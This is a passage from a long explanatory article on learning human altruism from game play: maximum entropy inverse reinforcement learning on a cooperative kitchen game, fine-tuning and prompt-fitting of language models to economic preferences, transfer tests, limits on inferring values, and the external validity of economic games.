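A small neural network turns these 18 numbers into a single reward, using a layer of 200 units and about 4,000 adjustable weights. Earlier versions of IRL often used a weighted sum, in which an onion in the agent's hands adds the same amount to the reward wherever the agent is standing. A network can make the onion worth more near the bridge than near the stove.

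The list leaves out the two scores, the clock and the other cook's calls for help. The algorithm therefore can't always distinguish a player who shares only when asked from one who shares at random. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the inferred rewards may capture players' sense of fairness as well as their altruism. But the reward can't directly depend on who is ahead, so it can't represent a player who stops sharing once the scores are level.

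### How maximum entropy IRL works

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, if every situation has a reward of zero, every way of playing is equally good, including the way people actually played. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could fit.

Maximum entropy IRL deals with this by assuming as little as possible beyond what the recordings show. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as a "most non-committal" reward function among those consistent with the demonstrations. The kitchen study used a version for neural networks from Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In that version, the probability that a person takes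 a particular path is proportional to:

e^(total reward along the path)

Under this method, paths with higher total rewards are more likely, but other paths are still possible, so it can learn from people who don't always choose the best path.

The algorithm starts with random network weights, which amount to a guess at the reward function, and then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to earn as much of the current reward as possible.
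2. Work out how often an agent following that policy would visit each state of the game.
3. Subtract those visits from the number of times the human players visited each state.
4. Change the network to raise the reward of states the agent visits too rarely and lower the reward of states it visits too often.

For the first step, Oliveira and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a common method of learning by trial and error.

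The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the network's weights, is:

∂L/∂θ = (μ_D − E[μ]) × ∂r/∂θ

Here L measures how probable the human play is under the current reward function, and θ is the network's weights. For each state, μ_D is the number of human visits, E[μ] is the agent's expected number of visits, and r is the reward. The final term is how much each weight affects that reward. The algorithm sums the result over all states.

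### A toy example with two states

Suppose players carry 100 onions, taking 20 to the bridge and 80 to the pot. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the walking and give each destination its own reward, without a network. The agent's probability of choosing the bridge is then:

e^(bridge reward) ÷ (e^(bridge reward) + e^(pot reward))

Both rewards start at zero, so the agent is expected to make 50 visits to each. That is 30 too many to the bridge and 30 too few to the pot. If the algorithm changes each reward by 0.01 for every visit of difference, the bridge reward falls to −0.30 and the pot reward rises to 0.30. The next passes go as follows:

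| Pass | Bridge reward | Pot reward | Agent's visits to bridge | Agent's visits to pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 35 | 65 |
| 3 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 29 | 71 |
| 4 | −0.54 | 0.54 | 25 | 75 |
| Eventually | −0.69 | 0.69 | 20 | 80 |

The changes shrink as the agent's visits approach the players' and stop when the two match. The pot's reward is then 1.39 higher than the bridge's. If players had taken 30 onions to the bridge instead of 20, the gap would have been 0.85, so a reward function learned from a group that shares more favours cooking less strongly.

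In this example, only the gap between the two rewards affects the agent's choices, so adding five to both would leave those choices unchanged. The negative reward for the bridge therefore doesn't mean that players disliked sharing. The gap also doesn't show how sharing varied between people. The same 20 gifts could come from ten players who each shared two of their ten onions, or from two players who shared everything and eight who shared nothing.

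To share 20 of the 100 onions, the agent also has to choose partly at random, because an agent that always went to the state with the higher reward would take all 100 to the pot. In the kitchen study, Oliveira and colleagues trained the policy to maximise expected reward. This method can push an agent towards always making its best-rewarded choice unless the programmer encourages variety. They do not report how often the trained agents shared, so it is unclear whether the agents shared at the same rate as the players.

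Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on simulated demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. They had chosen the true rewards themselves, so they could check the algorithm's answer. Nobody knows the true rewards of human cooks, but a designer could program simulated cooks to share at different rates, record their play, and check whether the algorithm ranks them correctly.

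### The sharing ratio

Oliveira and colleagues compared their four reward functions using a sharing ratio. They took sharing and cooking traces from the human recordings, used each reward function to score every step, and rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. They then calculated:

average reward of a trace = sum of its rescaled rewards ÷ number of steps

sharing ratio = average reward of a sharing trace ÷ average reward of a cooking trace

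For example, a sharing trace with rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 has an average reward of 0.5, and a cooking trace with rewards of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 has an average of 0.7. The sharing ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71.

The all-sharing agent had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino agent, the White agent and the never-sharing agent. The order of the Latino and White agents matches the difference in sharing between the two groups of players, although the Latino group also had a higher proportion of men.

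The never-sharing agent's ratio was above zero because sharing and cooking traces start the same way, at the onion store with an onion in the player's hands. An agent that has learned to value holding an onion will give some reward to the early steps of a sharing trace, even if no one used the bridge in its training data. For the same reason, the all-sharing agent gives some reward to cooking traces.

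The ratio as written can exceed 1, although Oliveira and colleagues treat 0 and 1 as the two extremes. A ratio of 1 means that the average rewards are equal, so an agent that valued sharing more would score above 1. Dividing the sharing average by the sum of the two averages would give a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

The ratio describes the learned reward function, not how often the agent gives. It uses the average reward per step, while the probability of a path depends on its total reward, so the ratio can favour sharing even when the agent is more likely to cook. Suppose a three-step sharing trace has an average reward of 0.6 and a six-step cooking trace has an average of 0.5. The sharing ratio is 1.2, but the total rewards are 1.8 and 3.0, so under the path formula the agent would be about 3.3 times as likely to take the cooking path. Counting gifts over many simulated rounds would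 measure the agent's behaviour more directly.

The ratios may also vary by chance. Oliveira and colleagues describe training one reward function on each set, but a second run with different starting weights might give a different ratio. To measure this variation, a designer could train several agents on each set, then randomly reassign the labels "Latino" and "White" among the players and train again. If the random groups often produced gaps as large as the real groups did, the order of the two agents would be weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

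### What the learned rewards contain

Oliveira and colleagues also examined how individual features contributed to the reward. If an onion in the agent's own pot counts as 1, an onion in the other cook's hands counted as 0.27 for the Latino agent and 0.08 for the White agent. An onion on the bridge also counted for more in the Latino agent's reward than in the White agent's.

The figure of 0.27 is a doubtful measure of the value of helping the other cook. Each trace ends when the player puts the onion on the bridge, before the other cook can pick it up, so any onion the other cook holds during a trace must have come from their own store or an earlier gift. The figure may therefore partly reflect how often the other cook happened to be carrying an onion while players were on their way to the bridge.

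A single value per feature also simplifies what the network does, because a feature's effect can depend on the other features. An onion in the other cook's hands might matter when the agent is near the bridge but not when it is at the stove. The article does not explain how the researchers reduced these effects to one number. They could instead show the reward for several complete situations, changing only who holds the onion.

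### Other ways to learn from human play

Researchers can also train an agent to copy people's moves, or use people's choices to adjust a language model. These approaches need different data and can fail in different ways:

| Approach | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | Recordings, a description of each state, and a simulator of the game | The reward fits the play but not the players' reasons |
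| Copying actions | Recordings of each situation and the move that followed | The agent has nothing to copy in an unfamiliar situation |
| Fine-tuning on fitted preferences | Choices with known costs and benefits, and a formula for people's preferences | The formula is wrong, or the trained model doesn't follow it |
| Fitting prompts | A language model, and the share of people who made each choice | The instructions fit one game but not others |

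The simplest method is to copy the players. In the kitchen game, a program would take the 18 numbers as input and learn to predict the player's next move, without a reward function or a simulator. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this would also produce agents that match each group's average behaviour.

A small mistake can take a copying agent into a situation no player encountered, such as being stuck in a corner, where it has no recorded example of how to get out. If it has a 2 per cent chance of making a wrong move at each step, it has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one in 50 steps. An agent with a reward function can practise in the simulator and learn to recover.

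Oliveira and colleagues tested their reward functions in other kitchen layouts and a donation task, but they did not train an agent to copy the recorded play, so their results don't show how much IRL improved on copying. A designer should train both kinds of agent, since copying uses the same recordings and takes little extra work.

### Fine-tuning on fitted preferences

A utility function is a formula for how much someone values each possible outcome. Researchers can fit one to people's choices and use it to predict what someone with that utility function would do in new games. They can then fine-tune a language model on those predictions, which means training an existing model further with them as new examples.

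Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried much of this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used a formula that Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger had fitted to the choices of 112 people. Leaving out one term, it is:

utility = own payoff − α × amount behind − β × amount ahead

The number α measures envy, and β measures guilt about being ahead. The missing term, weighted by κ (kappa), is a "Kantian" concern for what the player would earn if the other player behaved the same way.

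The estimated β was 0.24 for people and 0.61 for GPT-4o. If a player who is ahead gives up *c* so that another player gains *b*, their lead shrinks by *b* + *c*. As long as they stay ahead, they should help when β × (*b* + *c*) is greater than *c*, which corresponds to an altruism weight of β ÷ (1 − β). That weight is about 0.32 for people and 1.56 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o would give up a dollar so that another player gains as little as 64 cents.

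But GPT-4o probably wasn't weighing costs and benefits this way. When it moved first in a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated 97 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for people, and changing the payoffs made little difference. Lu and colleagues treat the estimates as a summary of its behaviour rather than a description of how it decides. Two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated except when accepting offers in the ultimatum game.

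Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, using preferences they chose themselves instead of the ones fitted to people. One was meant to be purely selfish, with all three weights at zero. The other was meant to be moral, with κ at 0.5 and the other weights at zero. They used human data only to set the agents' assumptions about how often an opponent would cooperate.

Each version learned from 400 invented prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first. Every example included the payoffs, the reasoning and the best choice. In one, the selfish player expects the second player to cooperate 28 per cent of the time after cooperation and 11 per cent after betrayal. The expected payoffs from moving first are:

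- cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16
- betray: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

Even a selfish player should therefore cooperate in this game.

Fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour but did not produce exactly the intended preferences. The moral version's κ rose from 0.05 to 0.41, fairly close to its target of 0.5, but its β was still 0.44. The selfish version's β fell to 0.22, close to the human estimate, instead of to zero, and its κ rose to 0.17.

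The selfish version also cooperated on every first move, even when its stated beliefs made this a bad choice. In one game, those beliefs implied an average of 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for betraying. Lu and colleagues suspect that they included too many training examples in which cooperating first was best, so the model may have learned to always cooperate first instead of learning the calculation behind that choice.

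This experiment did not test teaching altruism, since a Kantian player sometimes keeps money that an altruist would give away. But the same problems could affect a model trained on an altruism weight, so a designer should estimate the weight again after training, using games that were not in the training set.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a closer match for attitudes to risk. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, towards a risk aversion of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on choices the model had not seen in training. They trained the model to match the probability of each choice, whereas Lu and colleagues trained theirs only on the best choice.

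Matching probabilities would also be a good way to model altruism. The player with an altruism weight of 0.4 helps 73 per cent of the time when giving up 10 points gives someone else 30. A model trained on that probability could learn to help about as often, whereas one trained only on the player's best choice would learn to help every time.

The kitchen recordings do not yet give an altruism weight, so they are not ready for this approach. Researchers would also have to decide whether to train one model on average preferences or several on different types of people. A single model might not behave like any real person, just as the average in Bruhin and colleagues' study matched none of their three types.

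### Fitting the instructions instead of the model

Researchers can also search for instructions that make a language model choose as people do, without changing the model itself. Manning and Horton (2026) did this in *General Social Agents*, using GPT-4o and six dictator games that Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin had run with people. In one game, the dictator could take 600 and give the other person 400, or take 300 and give 700.

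Manning and Horton instructed each agent using ratings from 1 to 10 for self-interest, dislike of inequality and concern for the combined payoff. They tried 20 sets of ratings, each for three agents, and kept the set whose agents' choices best matched the human data. The average gap between the share of people and the share of agents choosing an option fell from 0.42 without special instructions to 0.20 with them.

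They then tested the same three agents on 20 more complicated games, in which one player could either choose an outcome or let the other decide. The error fell from 0.52 to 0.17 for the first player and from 0.29 to 0.15 for the second. In eight new three-player games, which 494 people also played, it fell only from 0.259 to 0.206.

People split fairly evenly between the two options in most of the three-player games, so an agent that tossed a coin might have done about as well. Manning and Horton do not report that comparison for these games. They did test agents with ratings for swimming ability, enthusiasm for taxidermy and love of the sitcom *New Girl*. Those agents had an error of 0.264, so the arbitrary traits did not help.

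Many different prompts can produce the same numbers, so one that fits the recorded play may still fail in other situations. In an example from Manning and Horton, "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" could match people's choices in a $20 dictator game but makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. Similarly, "share one onion in six" would roughly match the kitchen players' overall rate, but it would give an agent no reason to share more when sharing is easy or to stop when nobody needs an onion.

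Manning and Horton wanted to predict what people would do, which is a more modest goal than building an agent that acts on people's values. Their ratings do not translate directly into an altruism weight, and the same instructions may affect another model differently.

### Use by AI developers

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose using economic games to measure a model's preferences, train it towards chosen ones and test it before release. They say the examples and objectives developers use to shape a model's behaviour usually remain "only partially observable". That makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a commercial model has learned from people's play in helping games. The kitchen study and the experiments with GPT-4o and Llama show what researchers can do with such methods, but they are not evidence that large AI companies train their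 models this way.

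## Test what the trained agent has learned

A reward function can fit the recordings from one kitchen and still fail in another. Oliveira and colleagues therefore tested theirs in new layouts of the same game, and then in a task with money instead of onions. They also describe, but did not run, a harder test of whether people in the money task behave as the agents did.

### Six new kitchens

The researchers made six new layouts by moving the player's starting position, the onion store and the counters. In three, taking an onion to the bridge requires fewer steps than taking it to the pot; in two it requires more, and in one about the same number. The agents used the reward functions from the original kitchen, with no further training.

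The agent trained on Latino participants had a higher sharing ratio than the agent trained on White participants in all six layouts. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the original kitchen and in the three layouts where the bridge was closer than the pot.

The reward functions evidently don't depend on the exact floor plan, which makes sense because their inputs describe the agent's position relative to the onions, bridge and stove. Getting the same order six times is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same two reward functions produced all the results. If one of them favoured the bridge because of a chance event in training, it would probably do so in every kitchen.

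It is also unclear whether distance discouraged the agents from helping, because the sharing ratio uses the average reward per step. If the last step, at the bridge, has a reward of 1 and each earlier step has a reward of 0.2, a three-step trip averages 0.47 and a six-step trip averages 0.33, even though the reward at the bridge is the same. The ratio also relies on traces from human players, but Oliveira and colleagues report no human play in the new kitchens and do not explain which traces they used there.

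Human players would be worth adding. In the Farm Task, people helped much less when their partner's vegetables were farther away. If people also shared less in the kitchens with a distant bridge, an agent that had learned their values should do the same.

### Keep or Donate

The money task, Keep or Donate, has two agents with separate balances. Only the trained agent makes choices. At each of 100 time steps, it either keeps its money or gives one unit to the other agent, which is poorer. The rules are:

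- **Starting balance:** the trained agent has 5 units and the other has 2.
- **Expenses:** at each step, each agent loses 1 unit (80 per cent of the time) or 2 units (20 per cent).
- **Salary:** every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the trained agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the other receives 2. The game picks the interval and the larger salary at random.

Expenses average 1.2 units a step. If the game picks a new interval and salary each time, the trained agent earns about 1.25 units a step and the other agent only 0.25. The trained agent can barely support itself, and the other will soon run out of money without help.

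The trained agent receives a reward of 1 if it has any money and a reward of *w*, which is at most 1, if the other agent does. It also receives a penalty of 1 whenever its own balance falls to zero. The size of a balance above zero doesn't affect the reward.

Suppose the other agent is about to run out, and one donated unit would keep it going for one more step. Donating gains *w*, but it also raises the trained agent's own risk of running out by some amount *p*. Running out costs 2 in total, because the agent loses the reward of 1 for having money and pays the penalty of 1. Looking only one step ahead, donating is worthwhile when:

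*w* > 2 × *p*, or *p* < *w* ÷ 2

| Agent | Reward if the other agent has money (*w*) | Highest added risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Never-sharing | 0 | None |
| White | 0.08 | 4% |
| Latino | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| All-sharing | 1 | 50% |

For example, suppose the trained agent has six units and must pay three more expenses before its next salary. If it keeps everything, it runs out only if all three expenses are 2 units, which has a 0.8 per cent chance. If it donates one unit, it runs out if at least two expenses are 2 units, which has a 10.4 per cent chance. By this rough calculation, the added risk of 9.6 percentage points is acceptable to the Latino agent but too high for the White agent.

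The actual agents could not do this calculation, because they saw the two balances but not the time until the next salary. They learned from 100,000 practice episodes using Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much future reward each action will bring.

Over 100 test episodes, the Latino agent donated more often than the White agent. Both tended to donate more when they had plenty of money and the other agent had run out. Oliveira and colleagues got similar results when they doubled the episode length and when they changed the chance of a 2-unit expense to 10 or 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the trained agent's average expenses are 1.3 units a step, slightly more than it earns.

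### How much of the transfer was built in

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they, not the agents, made the connection between onions and money. They turned "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" into "I have the resource". They then copied over only the values of those two features from the learned reward function.

The choice of features is debatable. The original list also included whether the agent was holding an onion, which seems a closer match for whether the other cook was holding one. An onion in the pot is more like a resource already used. The value of 0.27 is also open to doubt because it may partly reflect how often the other cook was carrying an onion.

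The agent with a weight of 0.27 was almost certain to give away more than the agent with a weight of 0.08, because an agent that gets more reward when its partner has money will usually give more. A programmer who had never seen the onion recordings could have entered the same two weights and got the same result. Keep or Donate therefore shows that the weights have the expected effect in a new task, but not that an agent can recognise a new situation as a chance to be generous.

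The rules of the task also explain why the agents tended to help a partner who had run out of units. A donation that rescues a partner with none earns a reward, while a donation to a partner with five units earns nothing at that step. The agents could not have learned this tendency from the kitchen, because their inputs there did not include either cook's score.

How much the agents give also depends on the penalty, which the researchers chose. If the penalty is *m*, the highest added risk worth taking is *w* ÷ (1 + *m*). Without a penalty, this limit would be 27 per cent for the Latino agent and 8 per cent for the White agent. With a penalty of 4, the limits would be 5.4 and 1.6 per cent. Oliveira and colleagues did not vary the penalty or the features in the additional experiments they report.

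A better test would be to ask several people who had not seen the learned values to choose which kitchen features correspond to having money. The researchers could then check whether the Latino agent still donated more under each choice. For future work, Oliveira and colleagues suggest having agents learn general features from many tasks.

### The missing human test

These results don't show whether Latino people would donate more than White people in Keep or Donate. Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this, and they say a mismatch would imply that the AI is "culturally misaligned".

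In an experiment by Lee Cronk, Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who may send some back. The men behaved differently when the experimenter described the game in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a description can change how generous people are with money, their behaviour with onions may be a poor guide to their behaviour with money.

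The missing test would put people from both groups in the trained agent's place, ideally with a real person receiving the other balance. If the groups differed by 0.4 standard deviations, as they did in the kitchen, a test with about 265 people split equally between them would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Finding that Latino participants gave more would only weakly support the agents' predictions, because an agent that had learned nothing would correctly predict which group gave more half the time. The agents also make more specific predictions, such as that Latino participants will accept more than three times as much added risk as White participants to rescue a partner, by the one-step calculation. Researchers could test this by comparing what the two groups do at each combination of balances.

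If the predictions failed, the researchers would have to find out why. The agent might have learned the wrong values from the kitchen, or onions in the pot might be a poor substitute for money. The two groups might also differ in how they share onions but not in how they share money. Each of these problems would make the agent misrepresent the people it was trained on, but each would need a different fix.

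### Why behaviour can't settle what people value

Even if people and agents behaved alike in both tasks, the researchers would not know why the people helped. A player may leave an onion on the bridge for several reasons, each of which predicts something different in Keep or Donate:

| Why the player left an onion | What the same player might do in Keep or Donate |
|---|---|
| Concern for the other cook | Donate when the partner is about to run out |
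| Hope of a favour in return | Keep the money, because the partner can't give anything back |
| A norm of sharing food | Keep the money, unless the norm also covers cash |
| A mistaken belief that the bridge earns points | Keep the money |

Researchers have known about this problem since the early days of IRL (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cited in Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Observing someone in enough different environments can remove other ambiguities, but only if that person always acts in the best way for their goals.

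People don't, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between the two a planner:

planner(reward function) = behaviour

At least three combinations fit a player who regularly shares onions:

- The player wants to help and chooses the best actions for doing so.
- The player wants to do harm and always chooses the worst actions for doing so.
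- The player wants nothing and shares out of habit.

All three predict the same moves, so an observer couldn't tell them apart even with a perfect record of the player's behaviour. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner freely.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the cook who wants to do harm and always fails, however ridiculous that explanation seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. To turn the helpful cook into the harmful one, a programmer only has to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back, which adds almost nothing to the program. The cook who acts out of habit may need an even shorter program, because it only has to list the behaviour. A realistic description of a person, with goals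 and particular biases, will be longer. The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for "reasonable" languages.

Choosing the wrong explanation can lead to a large loss. If an observer assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever an agent does, there is a reward function that fits the observed behaviour and under which the agent's loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's goals or rationality that no amount of observation can supply.

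We can rule out the possibility that the kitchen players were secretly trying to starve their neighbours, but only because of what we already know about people, not because of the recordings. Maximum entropy IRL also relies on an assumption about people, which is that they usually choose better actions and make mistakes at random. A cook who never notices the calls for help violates this assumption by making the same mistake every time, so the algorithm will infer that the cook places little value on sharing. Controls such as checking whether players noticed the calls provide evidence that more recordings of the same game would not.

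### Watching people with different partners

If an observer is willing to assume that people are fairly rational, the next problem is to separate their altruism from their other preferences. A cook who often passes onions may care about the partner's soup, or may just like passing onions. Villin and Dimitrakakis show how an observer can tell these apart by watching the same person with different partners. In their model, each player tries to maximise:

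own reward + altruism level × average of the other players' own rewards

The altruism level works like the altruism weight, but it can also be negative, for a player who wants others to do badly.

Suppose a cook passes onions to a partner who wants to make soup. The observer then pairs the cook with someone who wants to wash dishes and has no use for onions. If the cook starts passing dirty dishes instead, this suggests that the cook cares about what the partner wants. If the cook keeps passing onions, the cook probably likes passing onions.

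Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can recover everyone's altruism level exactly if each player appears in two different groups and the other players behave differently enough in each. The observer can also recover each player's own rewards, apart from an unknown constant. Three cooks who work in pairs are enough, because each appears in two of the three possible pairs.

"Differently enough" means that the cook's actions must have different consequences with the two sets of partners. For each action, the observer calculates the probability of every possible next state with each set of partners, then combines these probabilities into a matrix. The matrix's rank, which measures how much independent information it contains, must be 2*S* − 1, where *S* is the number of states in the game. If the rank is lower, the observed behaviour may be consistent with additional changes to a player's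 estimated rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice.

The proof also requires several assumptions:

- Players know what the others want.
- Each player is equally altruistic towards everyone.
- A player's own reward depends only on the state of the game and that player's action.
- Players choose better actions more often, with the same amount of randomness for everyone, and correctly anticipate how the others will play.
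- The observer knows exactly how often each player would choose each action.

Real people are unlikely to satisfy all of these. Kitchen players shared more after a bot had helped them, so their altruism seems to have depended on how the other cook treated them. Players also can't know what a stranger wants unless the game shows them.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method on simulated players, whose true altruism they knew. One test used a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs. The first chef's own reward came from delivering soup, the second's from cooking and delivering, and the third's from cooking. The algorithm received 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the error in its estimates of the chefs' altruism was 0.076 with one pair and 0.008 with three. The error in its estimates of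 their own rewards fell from 0.225 to 0.016.

In a set of randomly generated games, using several groups instead of one reduced the main method's altruism error from 0.352 to 0.024. The reduction was smaller, from 0.059 to 0.040, for another method that assumed the same pattern of random choices the researchers had used to generate the data. Nobody knows the correct pattern for real people, so varying the groups may matter more when studying them.

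Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one of the three chefs with an AI partner and varied its altruism level from −8 to 8. When their algorithm had learned from all three pairs, the remaining chef did about as well as with a partner given everyone's true rewards. When an existing method had learned from only one pair, making the AI more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the AI had inferred the chef's rewards incorrectly.

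The onion recordings can't separate altruism from other preferences in this way, because the second cook ran the same program in Rounds 1 and 3 and always needed onions. A designer could add rounds in which the second cook visibly has no use for onions and see whether players stop sharing.

### When people know they are training an AI

An agent can also learn the wrong thing if people change their behaviour because they know it is learning from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), a study from Washington University in St. Louis, tested this with the ultimatum game. Participants saw 24 proposals for dividing $10, half labelled as coming from an AI and half from another participant. Each proposal offered them between $1 and $6, and if they rejected it, both sides got nothing.

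The first experiment had 213 participants. The researchers told 110 of them, chosen at random, that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did, but the two groups treated higher offers similarly.

Participants may have rejected low offers to get better ones from the AI later. The second experiment therefore included a group of 107 people whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group, at about the same rate as people who expected to face the AI themselves. Both training groups also rejected somewhat more of the higher offers this time, probably because they turned down more offers of $4.

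Rejecting an offer cost participants very little. Treiman and colleagues picked one of the 24 rounds and paid participants 5 per cent of what they had earned in it. Turning down $3 therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or about 0.6 cents on average. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently with more money at stake.

Participants who gave up money so that an AI would treat strangers fairly may have been acting altruistically, but Treiman and colleagues point out that they may also have hoped others would do the same for them. The researchers did not explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what effect rejecting an offer would have. Only the training groups saw a picture of a webcam, meant to remind them about the AI, and it may have made some of them feel watched.

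*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five further studies in which people changed their behaviour to influence an AI, and concludes that developers can't assume such training data is unbiased. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The change also continued after participants learned they were no longer training the AI, as WashU reports, so researchers can't assume that people's behaviour will return to normal once the training ends.

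These experiments concerned fairness, and Treiman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result extends to other games. But players in the kitchen game who knew that an AI was learning from them might well share more onions to set a good example. Their recordings would then show how they wanted an AI to behave, and the agent could be more generous than the people it was meant to represent.

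Oliveira and colleagues do not report whether their participants knew that the recordings would train an agent. If they knew, and this influenced one group more than the other, the difference between the agents would partly reflect how people felt about training an AI.

Researchers could avoid the problem by keeping the purpose secret, but people have a reasonable claim to know what their data is for. As a compromise, researchers could explain the training after the game and let players decide whether their data can be used. This wouldn't affect how people play the first time, but players who kept all their onions might be more likely to refuse, and the remaining data would then overstate how generous players are.

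Another option is to tell everyone about the training in the consent form, then remind a randomly chosen half before each round. If the reminded players shared more, the researchers could train a separate agent on each half and see how much the reminders changed what the agents learned. If both halves shared equally, the reminders probably had little effect, but the consent form might still have influenced everyone. To check that, they would need a third group that learned about the training only after playing.

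## Test whether helping in the game predicts helping elsewhere

An agent could reproduce the kitchen players' behaviour perfectly and still predict poorly how those people behave at work or in the street. Researchers test a game's external validity by having people play it and later giving them a real chance to help, without saying that the two are connected. They then check whether the people who give more in the game also tend to help more afterwards.

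Economists have run dozens of these tests, nearly all with games about dividing or pooling money. The results are still relevant to helping games, which could fail in the same ways.

### Reasons to expect a mismatch

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that behaviour in experiments depends on more than money. It also depends on moral considerations, on how closely other people are watching, on the context of the decision, on who chooses to take part and on the size of the stakes. They summarise the trade-off between morality and money as:

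utility = moral payoff (action, stakes, social norms, scrutiny) + wealth (action, stakes)

Suppose Ana can keep an extra £5 in a dictator game but would feel uncomfortable doing so. If the discomfort is as bad as losing £6 when a researcher is watching, but only as bad as losing £3 when nobody is, she will give the £5 away in the laboratory and keep it in private. If the amount rises to £500 and the discomfort only becomes as bad as losing £200, she will keep the money even with the researcher watching. Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics* reports that Levitt and List therefore expect experiments with low stakes to overstate altruism. In dictator games, though, people give only a slightly smaller share when there is more money to divide.

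These arguments are mainly about how much people give on average. If scrutiny made everyone give £2 more, the most generous people in the laboratory would still be the most generous outside it, and the correlation would not change. The correlation would fall if scrutiny affected some people more than others, perhaps because only some care what a researcher thinks of them. It would also fall if mostly helpful people volunteered for experiments, since the participants would be too similar to distinguish using a game.

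In a 2011 reply to Levitt and List, Colin Camerer argued that most experimental economists do not consider external validity especially important, and that laboratory and field results usually agree when researchers deliberately match the two situations. The first point is reasonable for an experiment that tests a general theory, and Levitt and List accept that such an experiment need not resemble any particular real setting. It is less help to someone who wants to use a game to measure altruism. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, considered the evidence on the second point too limited for strong conclusions until researchers had run more experiments linking the laboratory to the field.

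### Seven games and five real requests

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, compared the same people's behaviour in several games and several real situations. Most earlier studies had compared one game with one behaviour, which makes it easy to mistake a chance result for a real relationship. An earlier version of the study, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2015), lists every correlation they calculated.

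They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former University of London students, for three sessions in one week. In the first session, participants said how often they had done 20 helpful things, such as giving directions to a stranger or donating blood. In the second, they played seven games with £10 stakes and anonymous partners:

- two dictator games, so that everyone was the dictator once
- two ultimatum games
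- two trust games, in which the experimenter tripled whatever the first player sent
- a public goods game, in which four players paid into a pot that the experimenter doubled

Participants played each game once, and the researchers paid them for one of the seven, chosen at random.

The third session was a decoy, in which participants chose between consumer products. At the end, the researchers paid each person £30 in a mixture of notes and coins, so that everyone had change, and let them out about three minutes apart. Outside the laboratory, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five things:

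| Request | People asked | Share who helped or gave | Correlation with giving in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help carrying two large, light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% | 0.04 |
| Lending a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% | 0.06 |
| Money for a children's charity | 59 | 58% | −0.25 |
| Money for an environmental charity | 73 | 33% | 0.20 |
| Money for the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% | −0.05 |

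The dictator game barely predicted who would carry boxes or lend a phone, the two requests most like helping in the kitchen. The other games did little better. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that only one of the 40 correlations between the games and requests was statistically significant, and none was after correction for the number of tests. About two would be significant by chance if the games and requests were unrelated.

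The separate results are weaker evidence than they look, because few people faced each request. A study of 50 people has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.14, and not much better than an even chance of detecting one of 0.3. Also, only six people refused to carry the boxes, so there was hardly any difference in behaviour for a game to predict.

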